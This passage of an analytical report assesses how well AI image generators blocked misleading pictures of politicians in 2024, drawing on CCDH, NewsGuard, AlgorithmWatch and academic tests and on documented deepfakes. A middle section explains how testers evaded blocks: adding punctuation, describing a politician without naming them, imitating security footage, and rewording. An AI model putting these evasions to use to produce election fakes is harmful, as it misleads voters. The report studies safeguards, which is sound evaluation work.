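Three researchers judged the pictures. A picture met the standard if it matched the basic intention of the request, at least two researchers agreed that it looked realistic and had no obvious errors, and at least two agreed that it could mislead people. If a generator returned several pictures at once, only one had to meet the standard. CCDH counted a run as a failure if either round produced a picture that met the standard.

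By this measure 41% of the runs failed. CCDH published its results as percentages, which convert into whole runs as follows.

| Generator | Failures on voting scenes (of 20) | Failures on candidates (of 20) | All failures (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 13 | 13 | 26 (65%) |
| Image Creator | 15 | 0 | 15 (38%) |
| DreamStudio | 8 | 6 | 14 (35%) |
| ChatGPT Plus | 11 | 0 | 11 (28%) |
| All four | 47 (of 80) | 19 (of 80) | 66 (of 160) |

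DreamStudio failed in 35% of its 40 runs, or 14, and in 40% of the 20 voting runs, or 8. The other 6 failures therefore involved candidates.

ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator produced no misleading picture of either candidate, even after five reworded attempts at each request. ChatGPT Plus was also the only generator that made no realistic picture in the first round, so all 11 of its failures on voting scenes came from reworded requests. Twenty runs are too few to show that a block never fails. If ChatGPT's true failure rate on candidates had been 14%, the chance of no failures in 20 runs would still have been about 5%.

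CCDH also compared the four generators' written policies. All four prohibited misleading content, but only ChatGPT's prohibited pictures of politicians. Image Creator had no such rule and still stopped every candidate request, another case of software being stricter than the policy. Midjourney prohibited pictures meant to influence an election, yet it failed as often on candidates as on voting scenes. It began blocking pictures of Biden and Trump on 13 March, after the test, so its 13 failures on candidates are a baseline for judging that block and not evidence that the block failed.

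DreamStudio rarely refused a request, and its policy did not mention elections. It still did fairly well because many of its pictures contained errors that the researchers thought would give them away. Under CCDH's scoring, a picture of Trump in a jail cell would count as safe if his face was badly distorted. A better model with the same rules would therefore have scored worse. DreamStudio and Image Creator finished one run apart, although Image Creator had blocked every candidate and DreamStudio had mostly drawn them badly.

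The test design also makes the failure rates higher than a casual user's chance of success. Researchers had up to six attempts per run, and one good picture was enough to count the run as a failure of the block. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of working, the block would fail in about 65% of runs, which is Midjourney's rate. The 16% is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent: a tester learns from each refusal. The rate per run is more useful for judging the risk from a determined hoaxer, who can try as often as necessary.

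CCDH campaigns for stricter controls on technology companies, and three of its own staff decided which pictures looked real. Two of the three had to agree, which reduces the effect of one person's judgement, but all three worked for an organisation that expected to find failures. Their bias could have raised the failure rates for all four generators. It doesn't explain well why Midjourney failed 13 times on candidates and ChatGPT never did, because the same people applied the same standard to both. CCDH also did not test the pictures on ordinary viewers, who might have been easier or harder to fool.

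Of the 66 failures, 47 were pictures of voting scenes. Blocking images of politicians does not prevent most of these, because the people in them are anonymous.

### Midjourney after its block

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories II*, published in June 2024, tested Midjourney again after the company had promised to block images of Biden and Trump. The researchers compared it with ChatGPT and added four European leaders to the test: Olaf Scholz, Donald Tusk and Emmanuel Macron, who then led Germany, Poland and France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

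According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Midjourney produced misleading pictures in 40% of all the tests and in 50% of those about Biden and Trump, while ChatGPT did so in 3.3%. Midjourney's pictures included Biden under arrest, Macron in hospital and Tusk taking drugs.

Midjourney produced misleading pictures in 50% of CCDH's tests on the two men it had promised to block, and in 40% of tests on all six politicians. If CCDH ran the same number of tests on each politician, the rate for the four Europeans, whom Midjourney's announcement did not mention, was only 35%. One possible reason for the difference is that generators draw the most photographed politicians best, so a picture of Biden that got through was probably more convincing than one of Tusk.

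Midjourney's failure rate on Biden and Trump fell from 65% before the block to 50% after it, a difference that chance could easily produce in tests of this size. The researchers may also have become better at evasion by June, which would hide some of the block's effect. The two tests show that a persistent user could still get misleading pictures after the block, but not whether the block made them harder to get.

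The difference between Midjourney and ChatGPT is much too large to be due to chance. ChatGPT's 3.3% could mean one failure in 30 tests or two in 60. Both companies had said they would block images of the two candidates, but they enforced this differently. OpenAI removed names from requests and checked finished pictures for public figures, while Midjourney's block seems to have depended mainly on the words of the request.

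Users could sometimes get past Midjourney's block without trying. In July 2024 PetaPixel reported that the technology site Engadget had asked Midjourney for a picture of the president of the United States. Midjourney returned four pictures of Trump, although Biden was president. The request contained no blocked name, and the generator evidently associated the office more strongly with Trump than with Biden.

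### How the testers got past the checks

The evasions in the CCDH tests worked at different stages, so they help explain why some generators resisted them better than others.

A simple blocklist looks for an exact sequence of characters, so a small change in spelling or punctuation can prevent a match while leaving the name readable to the generator. In some cases the researchers added a single punctuation mark to a request that Midjourney had already blocked, and it went through. A developer can easily fix this by removing stray punctuation before comparing names. A prompt check that interprets the whole request should also catch the altered request. Such a small change still worked in June, which suggests that Midjourney had put little effort into the block.

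Prompts that describe a person without naming them are harder to block. They get past blocklists and past rewriting that only replaces names, and they may get past a prompt check if the description fits many politicians. CCDH's researchers combined details such as party, build, age and hair. OpenAI had given DALL·E 3 an output check that could catch the resulting pictures. The method worked on Midjourney, which suggests that Midjourney either had no check that recognised Biden and Trump in finished pictures or had one that often missed them.

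The researchers also changed the photographic style, for example by asking for a picture that looked like low-quality security footage. They did this mainly to hide the generator's mistakes. Blur and grain can cover a misshapen hand or garbled lettering, and viewers expect poor quality from a hidden camera. The change therefore does more to make an image convincing than to get past any block. It may also weaken checks on the finished image, because small or blurred faces are harder for software to identify. OpenAI's testers had found a similar weakness in DALL·E 3 the year before.

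Some reworded requests for voting scenes gave a threatening scene a harmless explanation or described its parts without mentioning fraud. This works against both a refusal by the chat model and a prompt check, since both depend on how clearly the request shows its purpose. An output check may not help either, because people queuing outside a school or papers in a bin are ordinary sights. CCDH also noted that the misleading voting pictures did not appear to violate the generators' policies.

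These methods can be combined, and CCDH did not report how often each one worked, so its tests show weaknesses in the checks but give no basis for ranking those weaknesses.

### Grok, which had no general block

On 13 August 2024, xAI added an image generator to Grok that did not generally block images of politicians, giving testers a prominent product to compare with DALL·E and Midjourney.

Reporters tested Grok's image generator in its first week for NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024). They obtained pictures of Trump and Kamala Harris holding guns, though Harris's face was unconvincing, and pictures resembling security footage of people stuffing ballot boxes. ChatGPT Plus refused the ballot request. When they asked for the current president, Grok, like Midjourney, produced an image that appeared to show Trump. The pictures had signs of AI generation, such as garbled text,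 but Eddie Perez, a former information integrity director at Twitter, pointed out that a hoaxer could remove these with ordinary design software.

Grok's limits changed while NPR's reporters were testing it: it drew people with guns on Thursday but refused on Friday. The reporters got around the new limit by using a milder word for the weapon. Grok also suggested a comic substitute, and when they accepted it, some of the pictures still contained realistic guns. A campaigner who requested a picture of Harris with a gun saw a notice directing users to official election information, but NPR's reporters saw no notice when they made the same request.

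A few days later NewsGuard tested Grok, Midjourney and DALL·E 3 with 20 requests based on false claims from its own database. *Grok AI’s New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster and Rubinson, 2024) reports that Grok produced a picture that could support the claim in 16 cases, Midjourney in 9 and DALL·E in 2. NewsGuard described Grok as at least 35% more likely than the others to do this, but the gap with Midjourney was 35 percentage points, not 35%. Grok complied nearly twice as often as Midjourney and eight times as often as DALL·E.

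Those totals cover many subjects besides politicians, including the Olympics, a mysterious disease and nuclear waste. Seven of the requests asked for a picture of a named politician.

| Generator | Pictures of a named politician (of 7) | Other requests (of 13) | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Midjourney refused all seven of NewsGuard's requests for images of politicians two months after CCDH reported that its block failed in 50% of tests on Biden and Trump. The most likely reason for the difference is that NewsGuard used plain requests, while CCDH reworded the ones Midjourney refused. If so, the block stopped people who asked directly but often failed when they reworded the request. This gives some support to the view that blocking deters casual users, although a casual user who thought of adding a punctuation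 mark in June might also have got past the block.

Midjourney may also have improved its checks over the summer. PBS reported that when journalists tested the block in March, the warning mentioned a banned prompt. By August the message attributed the refusal to an "AI moderator", which suggests software that judged the whole request. Midjourney also refused requests for Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky, Xi Jinping and Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the president of the Philippines, none of whom its March announcement had mentioned. But these requests were all for embarrassing or offensive images, so the scenes may have triggered the refusals, rather than the politicians. NewsGuard did not request a neutral image of any of the four.

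Grok drew Trump twice, Biden once and Macron once. It refused to show Zelensky with a Nazi symbol, Marcos taking drugs or Xi having a stroke. Its stated reason for refusing the Xi request was that it would not make pictures about anyone's unverified health problems, yet it had drawn Biden in a hospice. Brewster and Rubinson show only one answer to each request, so some of this inconsistency could be due to chance.

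CCDH tested Grok later in August with 60 requests about the election. Grok refused none of them in their plain form, The Independent reported. One of its pictures showed Harris taking drugs, much like the scene it had refused for Marcos. Grok drew Trump convincingly but had difficulty with Harris and the two vice-presidential candidates, Tim Walz and JD Vance. These poor likenesses were their main protection, though CCDH thought they might improve as more pictures of the three appeared online.

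Grok's result is hard to compare with Midjourney's 65% in the first CCDH test, because a tool can accept a request without producing a convincing picture. DreamStudio had also accepted nearly everything and still scored well. A fair comparison would need the number of Grok's 60 pictures that two of CCDH's three judges found realistic and misleading.

In the same test, CCDH also submitted 20 requests for hateful pictures. According to The Independent, Grok accepted only six when they were worded plainly but all 20 after rewording, and 16 of the 20 led to hateful pictures. Business Insider's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok generates fake US election images* (2024) says Grok accepted those 16, which may confuse acceptance with the final result. By either account, Grok had checks that could refuse a plainly worded request, but they stopped none of the 60 about the election, which makes its tolerance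 of those requests look like a choice.

### Were lesser-known candidates covered?

CCDH and NewsGuard mostly requested images of national leaders, who are the easiest people for a generator to draw and for a developer to put on a blocklist. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated systems, tested less famous politicians before the European election of June 2024.

Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes how the group wrote four harmless requests in German and English, such as one for a politician speaking to a crowd, and submitted them for every German candidate from the main democratic parties. The group used DALL·E 3, Midjourney and a version of Stable Diffusion set to produce photographic pictures, and collected about 8,700 images between mid-March and mid-April.

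The generators failed to return a picture in only 40 cases, about one in 200, almost all of them after requests in German. Kayser-Bril could not find out why. Midjourney refused any request containing the word "Trump", even though many other people share that surname, but had no comparable block on the German candidates.

OpenAI had promised in January that DALL·E would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. In the tests, it almost never did. But all three generators rarely produced pictures that might pass for the actual candidate, so the outcome was better for the candidates than the refusal rate suggests.

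Part of the reason was that DALL·E rewrote requests. It replaced one candidate's name with a description of a blonde female politician, so the generator never received the name. This also protects candidates too obscure to appear on a list of famous names. Programmers could see the rewritten request, but people using the ordinary interface could not, and they might have taken the image for a poor likeness of the candidate.

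The politicians' obscurity probably explains most of the results from the other two generators. Verma and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion needed a few hundred training pictures before it could reproduce a politician's face, and many candidates for the European Parliament have fewer. Some names also produced pictures of the wrong subject, and requests for Alexandra Geese, another member of the Parliament, sometimes produced pictures of geese.

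Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green candidate, was glad that the generators did not make deepfakes too easy during a campaign. But a wrong face gives less protection to a little-known candidate, because a picture of a stranger at a fascist rally, captioned with the candidate's name, could fool people who have never seen a photograph of that candidate. The invented faces could also be offensive. Given only the names, the generators put some women in headscarves and showed some candidates among angry people, which Kayser-Bril thought might reflect anti-Muslim bias. AlgorithmWatch did not count such stereotypes, because judging age, gender or ethnicity from a picture is unreliable, and invited readers to look through the images instead.

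Carola Rackete, the Left party's leading candidate, rejected realism as the standard and said generators should not depict anyone without consent. AlgorithmWatch's results do not settle that disagreement. AlgorithmWatch, like CCDH and NewsGuard, used only written requests, so its results provide little evidence about whether the blocks would stop a hoaxer who has a candidate's photograph.

### Ordinary requests over eighteen weeks

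A larger academic study avoided some of these problems by repeating ordinary requests over several months. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, criticised earlier tests for covering a narrow set of topics at one point in time. They also doubted that requests designed to break a generator's rules resemble what most people ask for.

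The researchers collected headlines about eight American politicians, including Trump, Harris, Biden and several possible vice-presidential candidates, from reliable and unreliable news sites. A language model turned 200 headlines into requests for photographs and wrote a second version of each request. Every week from 4 August to 30 November 2024, the researchers sent all 400 requests to DALL·E 3, a Stability AI generator and StarryAI, a smaller service based on an open-weight model, for a total of 7,200 requests to each.

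DALL·E refused 17% of requests and rewrote the rest. Every original request named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten ones still included a politician's name, and most of those used "Vance" as the first name of an invented man. Stability AI refused 15% of requests overall, and StarryAI refused none.

Stability AI blocked almost no requests until about two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped to roughly 64%, a change its average doesn't show. The higher rate lasted until two weeks after the vote, and during that period it blocked 96% of requests involving people on the two presidential tickets, compared with 31.5% for the other politicians. The researchers saw no clear policy change that would explain the jump. A tester would have called Stability AI permissive in mid-October and strict a week later. The CCDH and NewsGuard results have the same weakness, since each describes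 a generator at only one moment.

DALL·E's refusals were erratic in a different way. When it refused one version of a request, it refused a slightly reworded version only a quarter of the time. Someone who was refused could therefore often get a picture by rewording the request slightly, without knowing any evasion techniques. However, the picture would usually show an unnamed politician, because DALL·E removed the name from the request. Stability AI treated the two versions alike in nearly every case, but it left the name in the requests it accepted.

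Greene and colleagues examined the requests and refusals but not how closely the faces resembled real people, so their study does not show how many of the pictures would have fooled anyone. A rewritten description can still produce a famous face, as OpenAI had found with Nelson Mandela. The researchers also used the versions of the generators that companies offer to programmers, which may have different checks from ChatGPT and other consumer products. Microsoft, which sells its own image generator, helped fund the work.

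None of the tests measured how many people saw or believed pictures that had got past a block. CCDH did find that people were making such pictures with Midjourney, which showed most requests and pictures to all its paying subscribers. These included Trump under arrest, Trump playing golf with Vladimir Putin, and Biden giving money to Israel's prime minister. Users may have made them as jokes, wallpapers or hoaxes.

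CCDH also counted fact-checking notes on X that mentioned AI-generated pictures, and reported an average increase of 130% a month between January 2023 and January 2024. Steady growth at that rate would multiply the number more than 20,000 times in a year, so the average probably reflects large monthly swings from a very small initial number. X's users may also have become quicker to write such notes.

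Views measure voters' exposure better than CCDH's test results do, because a generator can fail half of the tests without many voters seeing what it made. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* found that harmful deepfakes received very few views in that election.

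## Which fake images circulated in the 2024 campaigns, and where they came from

In early 2024, supporters of Donald Trump made and shared AI pictures of him with Black voters, a group he was trying to win over from Joe Biden. The BBC's *Trump supporters target black voters with faked AI images* found dozens of such pictures and traced two of them to their makers. It found no evidence linking the pictures directly to Trump's campaign.

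Mark Kaye, a conservative radio host in Florida, and his team made a picture of Trump at a party with his arms around a group of Black women. Kaye attached it to an article about Black Trump supporters and posted both on Facebook, where he had more than a million followers. Several commenters seemed to think the picture was real, although some of the people in it had missing fingers. Kaye said he was a storyteller and had never claimed the picture was accurate. He said that if one picture on Facebook changed someone's vote, the problem was with that person.

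The other picture showed Trump posing with Black voters on a front porch. A satirical account run by a Trump supporter in Michigan posted it first, but it became widely known only when someone reposted it with a caption claiming that Trump had stopped his motorcade to meet the men. The satirist's post had more than 1.3 million views on X. A taxi driver in Atlanta believed the picture when the BBC showed it to him, and said it strengthened his impression that Trump supported Black people. Some X users who replied also seemed to believe it.

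Much of the deception came from the false caption, which required no image generator. A developer could have stopped that hoax only by refusing the satirist's original request, which was for a fairly harmless scene. The BBC did not identify the generators, so it is unclear whether the people who made the images got past a block or used a tool that had none.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tracked a similar picture, of Trump at a cookout. It apparently came from a parody account with nearly 143,000 followers that disclosed the parody only in its profile. X users attached fact-checks to one post of the picture, but not to two earlier posts, which received up to 369,500 views.

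### Midjourney's gallery and Grok's first weeks

It is usually hard to tell which generator made a picture already in circulation. In early 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) searched Midjourney's public gallery, so it knew which generator had made the images it found. They showed Trump being arrested, Trump playing golf with Putin, Biden paying Israel's prime minister, and Biden welcoming migrants at the US border.

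Midjourney had not yet blocked images of the two candidates, but its guidelines already forbade images made to influence an election. The gallery doesn't show why these users made the pictures, so it is unclear whether they broke that rule. CCDH called them "bad actors", but it did not report that anyone had posted these four pictures as genuine. The gallery was also incomplete, because subscribers to Midjourney's most expensive plan could hide their work, which gave anyone planning a hoax a good reason to pay for it.

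Grok's pictures were easier to trace because many users posted them on X soon after the generator launched there on 13 August 2024. Elon Musk reposted some of them. Reporters and a campaigner testing the tool made the pictures of Trump and Kamala Harris holding guns that NPR described that week. There is little sign that viewers mistook other users' creations, such as Trump as Rambo, for photographs. *Many political AI deepfakes are totally cartoonish* (Merica and Swenson, 2024) described many of the AI images then circulating as too absurd to fool even a naive viewer.

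Grok had no general rule against generating images of real political figures, but Black Forest Labs, which supplied the model, forbade users from presenting its output as a photograph of a real event. A hoaxer would therefore have broken a rule only by posting the image as real, and Black Forest Labs was unlikely to see the post.

In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) collected 231 deepfakes, a loose term for realistic or AI-made fakes of real people. These were posted between May and December 2024 and included 169 still images. People posted 149 of the 231 on six days between 14 and 20 August. The researchers connect this spike with the Democratic convention, which they date to 21 August, although it opened on the 19th. Grok's launch may also explain the spike, as it fits the timing at least as well. Musk, who was not a candidate,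 appeared in 38 of the deepfakes, more than Biden did.

Part of the spike may also have arisen because the researchers found deepfakes through fact-checkers, news alerts and an existing database, all of which probably picked up more of them while Grok was in the news. The deepfakes posted in the week before the convention drew less attention individually, averaging 22,809 likes compared with 60,978 for the rest.

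### Fakes without a candidate's face

Some of the best-known fakes of the campaign did not show a candidate. In August, Trump posted pictures on his social network suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* describes them as AI images of women in pro-Trump shirts, real photographs of one such supporter, and a fabricated picture of Swift endorsing him. It is unclear whether the maker of the Swift picture used AI or ordinary editing software.

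Swift later endorsed Harris and mentioned her fears about AI and misinformation. ISD, a research group that studies online extremism and disinformation, reports in *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content* that the fake endorsement pushed her to speak publicly, so it may have helped Harris more than Trump. ISD also found an AI picture of a Harris rally that a parody account had posted on 10 August. As with the cookout picture, only the account's profile mentioned parody.

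Other users claimed that a real photograph of a Harris crowd was AI-generated. PolitiFact noted that Trump made the same kind of false claim about a Harris crowd. Restrictions on image generators cannot prevent such claims, which sound more plausible the more AI fakes people have seen.

In September, Trump and JD Vance spread a false rumour that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, and AI pictures of animals appeared widely on social media, some of them posted by Trump. According to PolitiFact's *Not-so-innocent cat memes*, commenters discussed the rumour rather than whether the pictures were authentic. Ohio's governor said authorities had received at least 33 bomb threats by 16 September, but the effect of the pictures cannot be separated from that of the rumour. Meta's generator, which blocked images of the presidential candidates, easily produced pictures that could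 have supported the story.

### Images made by parties

In Europe, some parties published AI images on their own accounts. Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Elections*, checked the accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions from 1 May to 28 June 2024, which covered the European election and most of the campaign for a snap national election. They found 51 posts with AI images, 25 of them unique, and none were labelled. Three far-right parties published 49 of the posts: Reconquête (33), Les Patriotes (9) and the National Rally (7).

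The true number was probably higher, because Romano and colleagues counted a picture only when their own inspection and three software tools all indicated a fake. They left out several suspected fakes that they couldn't prove, and they included only one official account per party on each platform. The National Rally also ran a separate campaign, "Europe without them", which used AI images to blame Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen for the energy crisis and immigration. The party's official accounts shared only some of these images. Reconquête's leader, Éric Zemmour, promoted an AI-made video of Macron in a rain of banknotes, according to UNN's *Far right uses AI for anti-European propaganda in French elections*.

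Signatories of a voluntary European code of conduct had promised not to use deceptive content that altered candidates or officials, and to label anything made with AI. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) reports that Identity and Democracy, the European alliance to which the National Rally belonged, had signed the code but still used AI images. Romano and colleagues concluded that the National Rally's pictures of Macron and von der Leyen violated the code. They published the parties' engagement figures, but likes and shares don't show whether anyone mistook a picture for a photograph. Euronews (2024) called the effect on the vote difficult to assess.

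In Indonesia, the winning presidential campaign of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI to create cartoon avatars that made him look likeable. The cartoons were clearly not photographs, and the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that they softened his image without spreading false information. Much of the AI material in other Asian campaigns was audio or video. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) mentions hoax videos about Taiwan's outgoing president and AI messages from candidates in Pakistan and India.

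The table compares these cases by generator and rule, and adds whether a working block on images of politicians would have covered them.

| Images | Generator | Rule | Covered by a block on politicians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump with Black voters | Not identified | Depends on the generator | Yes |
| Midjourney's public gallery | Midjourney | No images meant to influence an election; broken only if that was the aim | Yes |
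| Trump and Harris on Grok | Grok, using FLUX | None against making them, but users could not present them as real photographs | Yes |
| Swift's fake endorsement | Not identified, possibly none | Depends on the generator | Only if the block included celebrities |
| Springfield's pets | Not identified | Depends on the generator | Only where a politician appeared |
| French party images | Not identified | European code of conduct, which some of the images contravened | Those showing Macron or von der Leyen |
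| Prabowo's avatars | Not identified | Depends on the generator | Yes, although they were plainly cartoons |

A block on generating images of real political figures would have covered Prabowo's cartoons and the images of Trump as Rambo, but these deceived few people, if any. It would not have covered most of the Springfield pictures. It would have been more useful against the pictures of Trump with Black voters, which fooled some people.

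### What the refusal counts measure

After the US election, OpenAI and Meta published figures on the image requests they had refused. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the vote. Meta's generator rejected 590,000 requests for images of the same five people over the same month, according to Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024).

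These numbers show that many people wanted such pictures and that the blocks were operating, but they don't measure how much harm the blocks prevented. One person who rewords a request ten times can add ten refusals to the count, and neither company reported how many people made the requests or how many of them wanted to deceive anyone. The companies also didn't report how many similar requests succeeded, which matters because a generator that refuses 590,000 requests and lets through 1,000 offers better protection than one that refuses the same number and lets through 100,000.

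The number of refusals can also fall when a block is working better, because users who learn that ChatGPT won't draw candidates may stop asking. It can rise without any benefit to voters if a filter starts to reject innocent requests that resemble forbidden ones. Meta's figure is more than twice OpenAI's, which could reflect a stricter filter, more users or more persistent ones.

A refusal prevents harm only if the picture would have misled someone and the user did not get it elsewhere. Neither company could see what users did on other services after a refusal. To estimate the harm prevented, the companies would have needed to know how many users gave up after a refusal and how often similar pictures misled people.

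### How much of it was deceptive

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide that the magazine Wired had collected. They found deceptive intent in 39, including four financial scams that used politicians' likenesses. Without the scams, 35 of 74 cases (47%) were deceptive. The most common honest use was campaigning. For example, one candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters.

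Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, a US education group, which found that "cheap fakes" (misleading edits made without AI) appeared seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the US election. In one cheap fake from India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

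However, people who could have made a fake without AI might not have done so. A party can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that is a lot for a hobbyist who posts every day. PolitiFact reports that the man who made a fake Biden phone message for the New Hampshire primary said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Without AI, Kaye's team might not have hired a photo editor to illustrate a Facebook post.

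Wired's list includes cloned voices, videos and chatbot errors, so the 47% is also not a rate for pictures of politicians. The classification depends on intent, which can change as a picture spreads. The porch picture of Trump, for example, was satire in one post and a hoax in another.

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database gives a lower figure. It collects fake political images and videos, including cheap fakes as well as AI material (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, 2024). *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorts 70 items about the 2024 US presidential election by how realistic they were and whether they flattered their subject.

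| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 11.6% | 10.1% |
| Unrealistic | 34.8% | 43.5% |

These percentages fit 8, 7, 24 and 30 items out of 69, so one item was probably left unclassified. Only about a fifth were realistic enough to be mistaken for genuine, and nearly half of those flattered a politician rather than attacking one. Wack and colleagues found that newer tools were no more likely than traditional editing to produce realistic attacks, but with only about eight such items, their comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

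AI images were much more common than these short lists suggest. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025), Chen, Ye and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether about 2.5 million images from posts about the US election between July and September 2024 were AI-made. Of the images it could assess, GPT-4o classified 12.3% as AI-made. Ten per cent of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of those images.

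The true share of AI images may be somewhat lower than 12.3%. In a trial with equal numbers of real and AI images, GPT-4o scored 0.96 on a combined measure of accuracy. If that score means it was right 96% of the time about both kinds, a true share of about 9% would have produced the 12.3% figure, because real images on X far outnumbered AI ones and even a small error rate among them adds many false positives. The study also measures the use of AI, not deception, so it counts a picture of Trump as a superhero the same as a fake photo of an arrest.

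According to the website Europarabct, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral cases in the UK general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and was concerned that realistic parodies might mislead voters. In *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the institute's later finding of "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" in the US campaign. In written evidence to the British Parliament, the institute reported no conclusive evidence that AI disinformation had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. The reasons it gave were that there was little AI disinformation compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that many of the people who saw it already agreed with it.

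Meta's figures also suggest that the problem was small. Clegg reports that, across the year's major elections, AI content on politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms. But the figure excludes any fakes they missed, and Meta had an interest in reporting that its platforms were safe.

### Did the safeguards work, or was the threat exaggerated?

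Fake images had less effect in 2024 than many experts had feared. One explanation is that the safeguards worked. Daniel Schiff, who helped build the deepfakes database, told PolitiFact that deepfake detection, public awareness and outright bans had all mattered. US intelligence analysts listed the restrictions on AI tools among the obstacles foreign propagandists would have to overcome. Clegg also credited Meta's existing policies with reducing the risk.

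The other explanation is that AI fakes were never as dangerous as people feared. Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters". Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation was never limited by the supply of fakes. People accept even crude false claims that match what they already believe, and are hard to persuade of other false claims however good the image is. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a study of AI images in the US campaign, found that their spread still depended on people selecting and sharing them.

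The number of fakes made without AI is consistent with two explanations. Hoaxers may have preferred older methods because they worked well enough, or they may have turned to them because ChatGPT refused their requests. If the refusals led them to use older methods, the blocks stopped AI images but did little to protect voters.

The events of August 2024 favour the second explanation, at least for image generators. If blocks had been the main obstacle to deceptive pictures, such pictures should have become common once Grok allowed them, and stayed common until the vote. In the data from Postiglione and colleagues, the spike ended within a week. They recorded no deepfakes aimed at only one party in the week before Election Day, although Grok was still available. Users could also make such pictures all year with other tools, including open-weight models and Midjourney, whose block was easy to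 evade. This evidence is limited because the dataset is small and its sources may have lost interest after August. It is also little help in judging the other safeguards, such as the $6 million fine for the fake Biden call.

Better evidence would show what people did after their requests were blocked. A developer can see whether they gave up, reworded the request or accepted a cartoon. Researchers could survey them about whether they went elsewhere, and use provenance marks to find out which generators made the fakes that spread. If most came from services without a block, hoaxers were finding alternatives, but if very few spread even from those services, a lack of demand would be the better explanation.

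Comparing elections before and after a developer changes its rules would also help. OpenAI dropped its block about five weeks before Canada's 2025 federal election, in which harmful deepfakes received very few views. This suggests the block had not been preventing a large number of harmful deepfakes, though five weeks gave hoaxers little time to react. By April 2026, The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026) described a very different situation in the United States. Generators had improved by then and campaigns had started using them, so the increase can't be attributed to the looser rules alone.

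A developer could separate these causes by keeping its block for a random selection of users during a campaign and lifting it for the rest. It could then compare how many pictures from each group circulated and how many of those misled people. But this would expose voters to any fakes made by users without the block.

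## Can a developer allow the person and still stop the deception?

A developer that allows pictures of politicians needs software that can assess what each picture shows, whether it looks like a photograph, and what harm it could do, because checking for a name or face can't identify the forbidden ones. OpenAI has published tests of software that does this. During the 2026 midterm campaign, outside groups tried to get past OpenAI's software and that of several competitors.

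### How OpenAI judges a picture

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 that September, with much the same sequence of checks. For Images 2.0, OpenAI first checked requests with classifiers, which are programs trained to sort requests into permitted and forbidden ones. By September, according to OpenAI, language models did this first check by comparing each request with the written policy. A request that passes goes to the image system, where another model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the text and any uploaded pictures and can block generation. If a picture is generated, the same model checks it before the user sees it.

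A classifier typically gives a request a score for each forbidden category, such as violence. OpenAI trained the reasoning model to work through whether a particular picture breaks a particular rule. This should help with politicians, because the same people and objects can be harmless or damaging depending on how they are arranged. A picture of a senator, a businessman and an envelope shows an ordinary office scene if the envelope is on the desk, but suggests a bribe if the senator is slipping it into a jacket.

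OpenAI also now judges failures less by whether a picture matches a list of categories and more by the harm it could realistically do. That suits a policy that allows images of public figures, since "contains a public figure" is no longer a useful category. But OpenAI then has to predict harm that depends partly on a caption the user hasn't written yet.

Mistakes by these checks also became more serious. OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing political deepfakes. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reports that in early testing the new model was much better at preserving people's likeness. This matters most for little-known candidates, because users usually have to upload a photograph to reproduce their faces.

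### What two checks catch between them

In its test of Images 2.0, OpenAI had an automated grader judge each picture ten times and used the consensus. The breakdown below is based on the published totals, which cover every category of forbidden content.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made from hostile requests | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
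| Caught only by the output check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of violating pictures | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

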